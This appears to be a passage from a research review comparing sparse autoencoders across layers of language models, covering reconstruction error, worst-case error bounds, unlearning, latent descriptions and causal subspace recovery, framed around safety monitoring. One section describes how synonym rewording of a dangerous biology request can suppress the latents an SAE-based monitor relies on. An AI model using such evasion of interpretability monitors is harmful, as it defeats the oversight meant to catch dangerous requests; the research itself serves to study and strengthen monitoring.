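Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal compared eight of Llama-3-8B's 32 layers. The original model had a loss of 5.29 bits and scored 63.4% on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of how everyday situations continue, where guessing gives 25%. The third column shows the limit that would remain with unlimited test text.

| Layer (relative depth) | Loss with SAE, bits | Limit with unlimited text, bits | Same top token as the original | HellaSwag accuracy with SAE |
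|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (13%) | 15.72 | 26.29 | 0.8% | 27.3% |
| 8 (25%) | 15.15 | 25.24 | 0.0% | 25.2% |
| 12 (38%) | 12.13 | 19.32 | 14.7% | 30.6% |
| 16 (50%) | 10.72 | 17.05 | 18.1% | 40.3% |
| 20 (63%) | 8.73 | 12.52 | 36.2% | 44.1% |
| 24 (75%) | 7.90 | 10.72 | 46.6% | 54.1% |
| 28 (88%) | 7.84 | 10.55 | 49.6% | 56.2% |
| 30 (94%) | 6.21 | 7.17 | 67.0% | 58.2% |

Later layers are easier to certify and lose less task performance. Two other multiple-choice tests showed the same trend, although on one, WinoGrande, layer 24 lost less accuracy than layer 30. In one example, the prompt states that no musician is completely silent on stage and that Mira is a violinist, and the model has to finish "Mira is not completely". The patched model's next token was "!" with the SAE at layer 12 and "silent", as in the original, with the SAE at layer 24.

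Layers 4–16 would fail certification with any amount of test text, but the boundary between layers 16 and 20 means little. The formula counts the SAE's damage twice, once in L and once in G. At layer 16, L is 10.72 bits, G is 5.45 and the missing latents add 0.88, so the total is just above the cut-off of 16.97. The layer would pass without the missing latents, and a longer calibration run might be enough for it to pass. At layer 30, eight times as much calibration text cut the share of inputs with missing latents from 24.7% to 0.3%.

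The poor results in early layers may also depend on how many latents the researchers kept. They used the 64 strongest for each token, whereas the Llama SAEs were trained to use 192. At layer 30, the certificate became informative after about 61,000 test samples with 32 latents, 5,000 with 64 and 1,000 with 128. The researchers did not compare the layers using 192 latents, so the SAEs at layers 4 and 8 may be much better than the table suggests.

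An early SAE could do badly because it reconstructs the activation poorly or because the many layers after it amplify a small error. To separate these causes, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal compared the patched and original runs after each further layer. With the SAE at layer 4 or 8, the runs already differed noticeably at the start, and the difference grew sharply within one or two layers. With the SAE at layers 12–20, the difference started smaller but kept growing. With the SAE at layers 24–30, it started small and barely grew. Late SAEs therefore benefited from better reconstructions as well as from having fewer layers after them.

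The pattern doesn't hold for every model. In GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers, the certificates for six layers between 0 and 10 were close together.

### The largest error near a sentence

The certificate averages over ordinary text, but a safety monitor also has to work on text that someone has chosen to defeat it. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, therefore bounded the largest error an SAE or transcoder can make on activations near those of a given sentence. They took sentences from Wikipedia, picked a word with several meanings in each, and rephrased the text before it. At each layer, they recorded the activation at that word for every version and drew the smallest box that contained all of these activations. For an SAE, the quantity of interest is

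δ* = the largest value of |hⱼ − SAE(h)ⱼ| over all points h in the box and all dimensions j

For a transcoder, the error is the difference between its output and the real MLP's output. A δ* of 2 means the worst point in the box has an error of 2 in some dimension. This error is not divided by the length of the activation.

Computing δ* exactly is not feasible for networks of this size, so Ladner and Althoff computed a lower and an upper bound. For the lower bound, they searched the box for points with large errors, moving step by step in the direction that increased the error. δ* is at least as large as any error they found. For the upper bound, a verification program passed the whole box through the network at once. Where it couldn't calculate the exact set of outputs, it used a slightly larger set that was sure to contain them. The final set includes every possible error and perhaps some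 impossible ones, so δ* can't exceed the largest value in that set.

In GPT-2, both the upper and lower bounds on the worst-case error rose with depth for SAEs and transcoders. A rise in the upper bound alone could just mean that the verification program became less precise in later layers. At layer 1, the SAE's error was verified to stay below 1 on a typical sentence. SAE results also worsened with depth in Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 3 1B (26 layers each), Llama 3.2 1B (16 layers) and a 28-layer Qwen model. The bounds were further apart in these models, so the size of the worst-case error is less certain.

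Errors were generally larger for GPT-2's transcoders than for its SAEs, which Ladner and Althoff expected because imitating a computation is harder than copying an input. But GPT-2's transcoders did better on another of their measures. They searched the boxes made from one-word synonym swaps for points where the 20 strongest latents differed most from those of the original activation. They then divided the number of latents that appeared in both sets of 20 by the number that appeared in either. Averaged over GPT-2's layers, this overlap was 0.79 for transcoders and 0.37 for SAEs. In Gemma 2 2B it was 0.57 for transcoders and 0.78 for SAEs, so which tool is more reliable under attack depends on both the model and the measure.

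Ladner and Althoff illustrate the danger with the request "Describe how someone could culture a sample using laboratory equipment available online." At layer 16 of Gemma 2 2B (62% depth), four of the eight strongest latents on "culture" had labels related to biology, such as mold growth and molecular biology. The researchers built a box from versions of the sentence that each replaced one word with a synonym, such as "somebody" for "someone". They found a point inside the box where all four latents had dropped out of the top eight, so a monitor that relied on them would miss the request.

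However, there may be no sentence that produces that point. The box contains every combination of values between the recorded extremes, and most of those combinations may never occur. The example shows that a small change to an activation can hide the relevant latents, but an attacker would still have to find words that cause it.

The size of the boxes also makes the layers harder to compare. In a separate test at layer 6 of GPT-2, Ladner and Althoff used boxes of fixed size. Extending the box by 0.1 instead of 0.01 in each direction raised the median verified bound from 11 to 320. If the activations for paraphrases are more spread out in later layers, the bounds would rise with depth even if the SAEs were equally good at every layer.

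The large worst-case errors in later layers come at least partly from how SAEs are trained, which usually rewards only accurate reconstruction on ordinary text. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2's layer-6 SAE to keep its worst-case error small, the verified bound on that error fell by about 90%. The average number of active latents fell from 74 to 14, and reconstruction of the original sentences became slightly worse. The same training also kept the worst-case error small in later layers.

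### Editing and explaining with latents

An SAE can also fail at a task even if its reconstruction is good. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) tested SAEs on eight measures, including unlearning, which means removing a model's knowledge of a subject. They chose latents that are often active on text about dangerous biology but rarely on Wikipedia articles, and forced each one to a negative value whenever it became active. They tried several settings and kept those that preserved at least 99% of the model's accuracy on unrelated subjects such as history and geography. The score depends on how far accuracy on questions about dangerous biology fell under those settings.

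They ran this test on Gemma Scope SAEs at layers 5, 12 and 19 of Gemma 2 2B and layers 9, 20 and 31 of the 42-layer Gemma 2 9B. Unlearning worked best at the earlier layers, though results varied a lot between those layers. At the latest layer tested in each model (73–74% depth), scores were near zero for every dictionary size.

On the same SAEs, however, sparse probing scores improved with depth. In sparse probing, a classifier uses only a few latents to identify a property of a text, such as its language, its sentiment or the profession it describes. The result shows that the same SAE can score poorly on editing and well on detection. The two tests covered different subjects, though, so it doesn't show that the late SAEs had good latents for dangerous biology.

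The unlearning failure may come mostly from intervening too late, rather than from what the SAE captures. In another part of the benchmark, Karvonen and colleagues point out that removing latents for a word's first letter no longer affects the model's spelling when done in later layers, because the model has already moved the information to the last token. Knowledge about biology might likewise have reached the answer before layer 19 or 31, and then changing even a perfect latent there would be too late. Editing the same layer with a direction from a labelled probe would help distinguish a bad SAE from a bad place to intervene.

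Explanations of latents give yet another ranking of the layers. In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to describe SAE latents in words and scored the descriptions in two main ways. The input score is the share of latents that activate more on texts written to fit the description than on neutral texts. For the output score, the researchers amplified the latent while the model wrote one text, and a different random latent for each of two others. A judge model then picked which of the three texts matched the description, so guessing gives 33%.

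They tested Gemma 2 9B at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% depth. The input score measures how well a description predicts what activates a latent, and the output score measures how well it predicts what the latent does. Both scores were highest at 30% depth and dipped at 50%. The input score then recovered and stayed above 80%, while the output score fell to its lowest value at 90% depth.

The mid-depth dip was much larger in Gemma 2 27B, which has 46 layers. Between layer 10 (22% depth) and layer 22 (48%), the input score fell from 82.7% to 51.0% and the output score from 67.7% to 38.3%, not far above guessing. Scores for GPT-5's descriptions also fell, from 72.7% to 46.7% for input and from 62.0% to 40.0% for output, so the dip isn't specific to He and colleagues' method. It could still come from the SAE, the model's representations or the difficulty of describing abstract latents in a sentence.

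Late latents can have clear effects on the output despite the low output score at 90% depth. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) calculated directly from the weights which tokens each latent makes more likely. They counted a latent as meaningful if its top tokens were related, such as "freezer", "ice" and "cold". In the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B, almost no latents passed this test in the earliest layers, but more than half passed at the last layer. In Gemma 2 2B and 9B, the share that passed was high in the first layers, lower in the middle and high again towards the end.

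Liu and Deng checked their method by setting latents to zero in Gemma 2 9B and Llama-3.1-8B. In 88–100% of the pairs they tested at each layer, removing a meaningful latent changed the score of its top token more than removing a comparable latent without related tokens did. So the outputs of late latents can be quite easy to read as lists of tokens, even though written descriptions predict them poorly. The descriptions may do poorly because He and colleagues first trained their model on descriptions based on the texts that activate each latent, and those texts may have little in common with the tokens that a late latent promotes. Liu and Deng's measure has the opposite bias, since it would count a middle-layer latent for deception as meaningless if the latent didn't promote a group of related tokens.

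### Why the rankings disagree

Some of the disagreement must come from differences between models, SAEs and settings, but it persists within a single model family and SAE collection. Every result in this table comes from Gemma Scope SAEs on Gemma 2 2B or 9B.

| Measure | Model | Where SAEs do worst |
|---|---|---|
| Average relative error on web text (Zaher and colleagues) | 2B and 9B | Mid-depth and the final layers |
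| Largest absolute error near a sentence (Ladner and Althoff) | 2B | Late layers |
| Unlearning dangerous biology (Karvonen and colleagues) | 2B and 9B | Latest layer tested (73–74%) |
| Sparse probing (Karvonen and colleagues) | 2B and 9B | Earliest layer tested (19–21%) |
| Predicting a latent's effect from its description (He and colleagues) | 9B | 90% depth |
| Share of latents that promote related tokens (Liu and Deng) | 2B and 9B | Middle layers |

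One reason the tests disagree is that layers can rank differently on average error than on worst-case error. Suppose an SAE at one layer has an error of 2% on each of 100 tokens, while an SAE at another layer has an error of 1% on 99 tokens and 50% on the last. The second SAE has the lower average, about 1.5%, but a much higher maximum. Zaher and colleagues' average also leaves out the highest 5% of errors, the kind Ladner and Althoff were looking for.

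Activation length also matters because relative error uses squared lengths. Vectors in the residual stream usually get longer with depth. Ladner and Althoff found that the thresholds below which latents stay off also seem to rise with depth in Gemma 2 2B, as one would expect if activations grow. The table shows how this growth affects relative error.

| Length of activation | Length of error | Relative error |
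|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1% |
| 100 | 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 10 | 1% |

The same absolute error is 100 times smaller relative to the longer vector, and two SAEs with the same relative error can differ tenfold in absolute error. An absolute measure therefore tends to make late layers look worse, even if the SAEs there are just as accurate for the size of their inputs. Relative error often predicts the effect on the model better, because each layer rescales the residual stream before processing it.

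The number of remaining layers affects the certificate and the unlearning test in opposite ways. An error at layer 4 of Llama-3-8B passes through 28 more layers, which can magnify it, though later layers in other models can partly repair such an error. An error at layer 30 has few layers left in which to grow. But a deliberate edit also needs later layers to act on it, so placing an SAE late can both protect the model's output from the SAE's mistakes and make the SAE's latents less useful for changing the model's behavior.

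Which layer is worst therefore depends on the measure, and the right measure depends on what the SAE is for. Flagging dangerous requests requires latents that separate them from harmless ones, even when an attacker rewords the dangerous requests. If the goal is to remove dangerous knowledge, the latents must be at a layer before the model uses that knowledge. An SAE can have a low average error on web text without meeting either need.

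## Whether the part SAEs leave out matters

An SAE's reconstruction error, however large, matters only if the model uses what the SAE left out, and even a small error is serious if it contains the signal that marks a request as harmful.

Researchers have to work with the error itself to tell such cases apart. They can compare its effect on the model's output with the effect of other changes of the same size, add parts of it back, or remove it from a computation they already understand. They can also find the part of an activation that causes some behaviour and check whether SAE latents can express that part.

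### Errors compared with random changes

In March 2024, a researcher working with GPT-2 Small (12 layers) reported that SAE errors seemed unusually damaging. He replaced the residual stream at one layer with an SAE's reconstruction and measured the change in next-token probabilities using KL divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. For comparison, he replaced the same activation with a random point at the same distance from it. At every layer, the KL divergence was about 2 to 4.5 times as large for the reconstruction as for the random point. For SAEs trained on attention outputs, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

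This raised the worry that SAEs systematically drop what the model needs. But a random point is a weak baseline, because later layers may barely respond to a random change. Real activations vary much more along some directions than others, and most of a random change falls along directions where they hardly vary.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated the comparison with more realistic changes. They took two other activations, x₁ and x₂, and moved the original activation x a distance ε along the difference between them:

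x′ = x + ε (x₁ − x₂) / ‖x₁ − x₂‖

In one version, x₁ and x₂ were real activations from other text, and in another they were random vectors with the same average and pattern of variation as real activations. An earlier baseline moved x towards another activation, which does extra damage because it also subtracts part of x.

The SAE's reconstruction generally changed the predictions about as much as these realistic changes did. The match was close at layer 6 (50% depth) but varied considerably at other layers, and Lee and Heimersheim do not explain why. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) also found that the model is more sensitive to changes towards activations it actually produces than to changes in random directions.

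SAE errors therefore don't look abnormally harmful for their size, at least in GPT-2 Small, but they still do about as much damage as adding a difference between two real activations. An error's size also doesn't fully predict its damage. Lee and Heimersheim tested SAEs trained to preserve the model's output instead of its activations, and these made large reconstruction errors but changed the predictions relatively little.

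### Linear and nonlinear error

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, asked what the error consists of. They fitted a matrix B that predicts an SAE's error from the original activation x, and split the error into the predicted part and the rest:

x − x̂ = Bx + n

Here Bx is the linear error and n is the nonlinear error. The split can reveal features that the SAE hasn't learned. If the model stores a signal along a direction v of length 1 and the SAE has no latent for it, the missing piece is (v · x)v, which is linear in x, so B can learn it. If the error instead comes from a latent switching on or off at its threshold, the error jumps, and no matrix can reproduce it exactly.

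Engels and colleagues tested SAEs for Gemma 2 2B (26 layers), Gemma 2 9B (42 layers) and Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers). They fitted B on 150,000 activations and tested it on another 97,000. It explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE, and often about half. B could have explained part of the error by correcting the length of the reconstructions, since Gemma Scope's were about 10% shorter than the real activations. But it did more than that, because the error it predicted pointed in a clearly different direction from the activation (a cosine similarity of about 0.5).

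The size of the error was easier to predict than its direction. Through most of the network, a linear probe on the activation explained about 80–95% of the variation in error size between tokens, but it did much worse in the first few and last few layers. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the tokens that larger SAEs reconstructed poorly were mostly the same ones that smaller SAEs did.

Depth also affected how much a larger dictionary helped. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B (46% and 48% depth), larger dictionaries reduced the linear error but left the nonlinear error roughly constant for the same number of active latents. At the earlier and later layers tested, the nonlinear error fell somewhat, though there were fewer SAEs to compare. This pattern is consistent with the high mid-depth error floors that Zaher and colleagues attribute to curved activations.

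Nonlinear error could be just noise that the SAE adds, so Engels and colleagues tested whether it matters to the model's predictions at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. They added either the linear or the nonlinear part of the error back to the reconstruction and let the model continue. Each part recovered roughly as much of the lost performance as its size would suggest, with perhaps a slight advantage for the linear part, so the predictions depend on both. But adding back either part also brings the activation closer to one the model would normally produce, so the recovery doesn't prove that the nonlinear part contains meaningful features.

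Later work supports the idea that some linear error consists of unlearned features. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained SAEs only on medical text, using layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B (77% and 48% depth). Their SAEs explained about 15–20% more of the variance than Gemma Scope SAEs and left a smaller error, with a smaller share of it linear. The experiments on lying did not compare SAEs trained on different texts. The medical result suggests that training an SAE on lies or harmful requests could recover some missing features, although medical text is much easier to collect than examples of a model's own strategic lies.

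### Removing the error from a grammar task

*What Is the Functional Role of SAE Errors?*, by Taras Kutsyk, Tim Hua and colleagues, reports a more direct test on Gemma 2 2B. The model had to continue phrases such as "The girls that the assistants hate" with a verb that agrees with "girls". In every layer except the last two, the researchers replaced the SAE error at the last token with its average over all the prompts. They scored the result on a scale where 1 is the full model's preference for the correct verb and 0 is the preference left after averaging everything.

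The score fell to 0.13. Restoring a few dozen latents in layers 18–19 (69–73% depth) to their original values raised it to about 0.8, so the errors in earlier layers seem to carry information that the model uses to compute those latents. In a separate test, averaging the errors in eight consecutive layers at a time lowered the score most for layers 11–18 (42–69% depth), to about 0.3.

Averaging can also push a model into states it never normally reaches, which would hurt performance even if the errors contained nothing useful. But copying errors from a sentence whose subject was singular instead of plural pushed the model towards the other verb form, which is hard to explain unless the errors contain information about the subject.

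The critical layers overlap with the middle layers where SAE reconstruction error peaks in Gemma 2, but the task may explain this overlap just as well as the SAEs do. The model moves information about the subject to the last token at around layer 16, so the SAE error at that token in a much earlier layer contains less of that information.

In the same project, researchers trained probes on the SAE error to see what information it contained. At first, these probes seemed to beat probes trained on the full activation, even at classifying whether a statement was true. In further tests on other datasets, the advantage disappeared when the researchers switched to a better method of fitting the probes, so they attribute the early result to poor training settings. These results don't suggest that SAEs selectively leave information about truth in the error.

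Probes on the SAE error can also succeed without detecting anything the model learned in training. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a proof that suitable random one-layer MLPs already make combinations of features readable, such as whether two properties are both present.

### ScopeSAE and the direction of the next word

*ScopeSAE* (Zeng, Fu and colleagues, October 2026) provides the strongest evidence that the part SAEs leave out can be unimportant, or even unhelpful. They reported that replacing activations with their SAE's reconstructions made Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct predict text better. They used layers 3–11 of the model's 16 (19–69% depth).

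An ordinary SAE reconstructs activations from one layer. For ScopeSAE, Zeng and colleagues chose a layer separately for each token. They computed the gradient g, the direction in which a small change to the activation h most increases the probability of the next token. They scored each layer by g · h, rescaled the scores, and picked the layer with the highest rescaled score. They then trained a single SAE on the chosen activations.

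To see what this SAE leaves out, they measured how closely several vectors line up with the gradient. The table gives the average absolute cosine similarity.

| Vector | Alignment with the gradient |
|---|---|
| Residual (what the SAE leaves out) | 0.0103 |
| Random vector | 0.0176 |
| Original activation | 0.0329 |
| SAE reconstruction | 0.0420 |

At all nine layers, the residual is thus closer to a right angle with the gradient than a random vector would be. Zeng and colleagues then split the residual into a part along the gradient and a part at right angles to it, and added each back to the reconstruction separately. Adding the part along the gradient lowered the loss from 3.778 to 3.667, while adding the other part raised it to 4.108. They conclude that their SAE improves predictions by removing the part at right angles to the gradient.

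The part SAEs leave out can matter even though its cosine with the gradient is small. A cosine of 0.01 means that the part aligned with the gradient makes up about 0.01% of the residual's squared length, yet restoring it lowered the loss by 0.111. Restoring the part at right angles to the gradient raised the loss by even more. A gradient describes only the effect of very small changes, so a large change at right angles to it can still affect the output.

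An SAE can lower the loss and still change the model's behaviour. The KL divergence between the original model's output probabilities and those with the SAE inserted was more than four times as large for ScopeSAE as for an ordinary SAE. ScopeSAE lowered the loss by 0.438 on tokens where the model's top guess was right, but raised it by 0.144 where the guess was wrong. So the reconstruction mostly makes the model more confident in its top guess, and the part the reconstruction leaves out may include support for alternatives.

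Reconstructions also lowered the loss in Qwen2.5-0.5B (24 layers), Qwen2.5-7B (28 layers) and Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers), though the alignment measurements come only from Llama-3.2-1B. But when Zeng and colleagues trained an ordinary SAE at every layer of Llama-3.2-1B, every one raised the loss. The increase was 0.070 at layer 3 and 0.114 at layer 11, and it was largest at the last layer, layer 15, at 0.389. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, by contrast, found the smallest increase near the end of Llama-3-8B.

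For safety, the main limitation is that Zeng and colleagues measured alignment with the next-token gradient on ordinary web text. A signal that matters only when a user asks for something dangerous would have little effect on those tokens, so it could be almost entirely at right angles to that gradient. Cui, Shen and Yang found in *SAE Interventions are Unreliable* (June 2026) that the part of an activation an SAE leaves out can influence whether a model refuses or complies. The two findings are compatible, because a component can be unhelpful for predicting web text on average and still matter for a particular behaviour.

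### Can a few latents express what the model uses?

A better test would start with a part of the activation that has been shown to control a behaviour. *Geometry, Not Scale Alone, Predicts Sparse Recovery of Causal Subspaces* (ICML 2026) does this using distributed alignment search (DAS), which looks for a small set of directions (a subspace) that carries a particular variable.

For example, suppose the correct answer to one multiple-choice question is A and the correct answer to another is B. The researcher runs the model on both and records the activations h₁ and h₂ at the same site, meaning a particular place in the network. The intervention then copies only one part of h₂ into the first run:

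h₁′ = h₁ + P(h₂ − h₁)

P keeps only the part of the difference that lies in the subspace. DAS adjusts the subspace until the swap makes the model answer B to the first question, and does the same across many other pairs.

The next step, causal sparse distillation, tests whether changing only a few latents in an existing SAE can reproduce the effect of this swap. The score is the sparse version's success rate as a fraction of the original swap's. If the original swap changed 90% of answers as intended and the sparse version changed 72%, the score would be 0.80.

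This test addresses whether the missing part matters more directly than average error does. Average error weights each direction by its share of the activation's squared length. Here, an SAE's score doesn't drop if it misses material outside the causal subspace, but drops sharply if it misses a tiny component that controls the answer. The test also measures success by what the model does. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) shows why measuring behavior is necessary. In its toy models, some latents matched a true feature almost perfectly but had no causal effect. This happened for 9% of matched features in an excellent SAE and up to 77% in a poor one.

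The ICML paper's main result concerns where sparse recovery works. Across combinations of model, site and SAE in the Gemma and Qwen families, two properties of the SAE's decoder predicted the score. One is how closely the best-aligned decoder directions match the causal subspace. The other is stable rank, which is roughly the number of independent directions that a set of vectors covers:

stable rank = (sum of squared singular values) / (largest squared singular value)

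Three perpendicular vectors of equal length have a stable rank of 3, while three copies of the same vector have a stable rank of 1.

When the researchers predicted each combination's score from the others, the R² was 0.89 (95% interval 0.79–0.95). It was 0.80 when they left out a whole model at a time. Predicting from model size alone gave an R² of −2.00, much worse than always guessing the average. Some sites in larger models recovered well, but at one site in a 27-billion-parameter model, the original swap worked while a few latents could not reproduce its effect.

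The 0.89 measures how well geometry predicts recovery. It doesn't mean that SAEs recover 89% of what the model uses. Because it pools many sites, it also doesn't show whether recovery is worse at some depths than at others.

Even a high score can mislead. When the researchers repeated the test with randomly chosen latents, the selected latents beat the random ones on multiple-choice questions at sites where the method worked. But on RAVEL, a benchmark of facts about things such as cities, random latents sometimes did about as well. In those cases, the SAE can express the causal subspace, but the selected latents don't explain it. The method can pick the right latents when they exist. *A Benchmarked Diagnostic for Sparse Decomposability of Dense Causal Subspaces* tested it on artificial data with known answers, where it identified exactly the right latents even when misleading ones were correlated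 with them.

Neither task concerns safety, because answering multiple-choice questions and recalling facts about cities involve no refusal, recognition of harm, deception or planning. To adapt the test to safety, researchers could look for a subspace that controls whether a chat model refuses, then measure how much of the subspace's effect a few SAE latents recover at each layer.

They would also have to check what the subspace represents. *Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment* used DAS to find what looked like a subspace for arithmetic truth in three chat models, since changing it could turn wrong answers into right ones. But on new examples, a probe on this subspace predicted the model's answer perfectly and the correct answer no better than chance. A subspace that controls refusal could similarly encode the decision to refuse, while the recognition of harm is stored elsewhere.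 An SAE might then recover the whole subspace and still miss the harm signal needed for monitoring.
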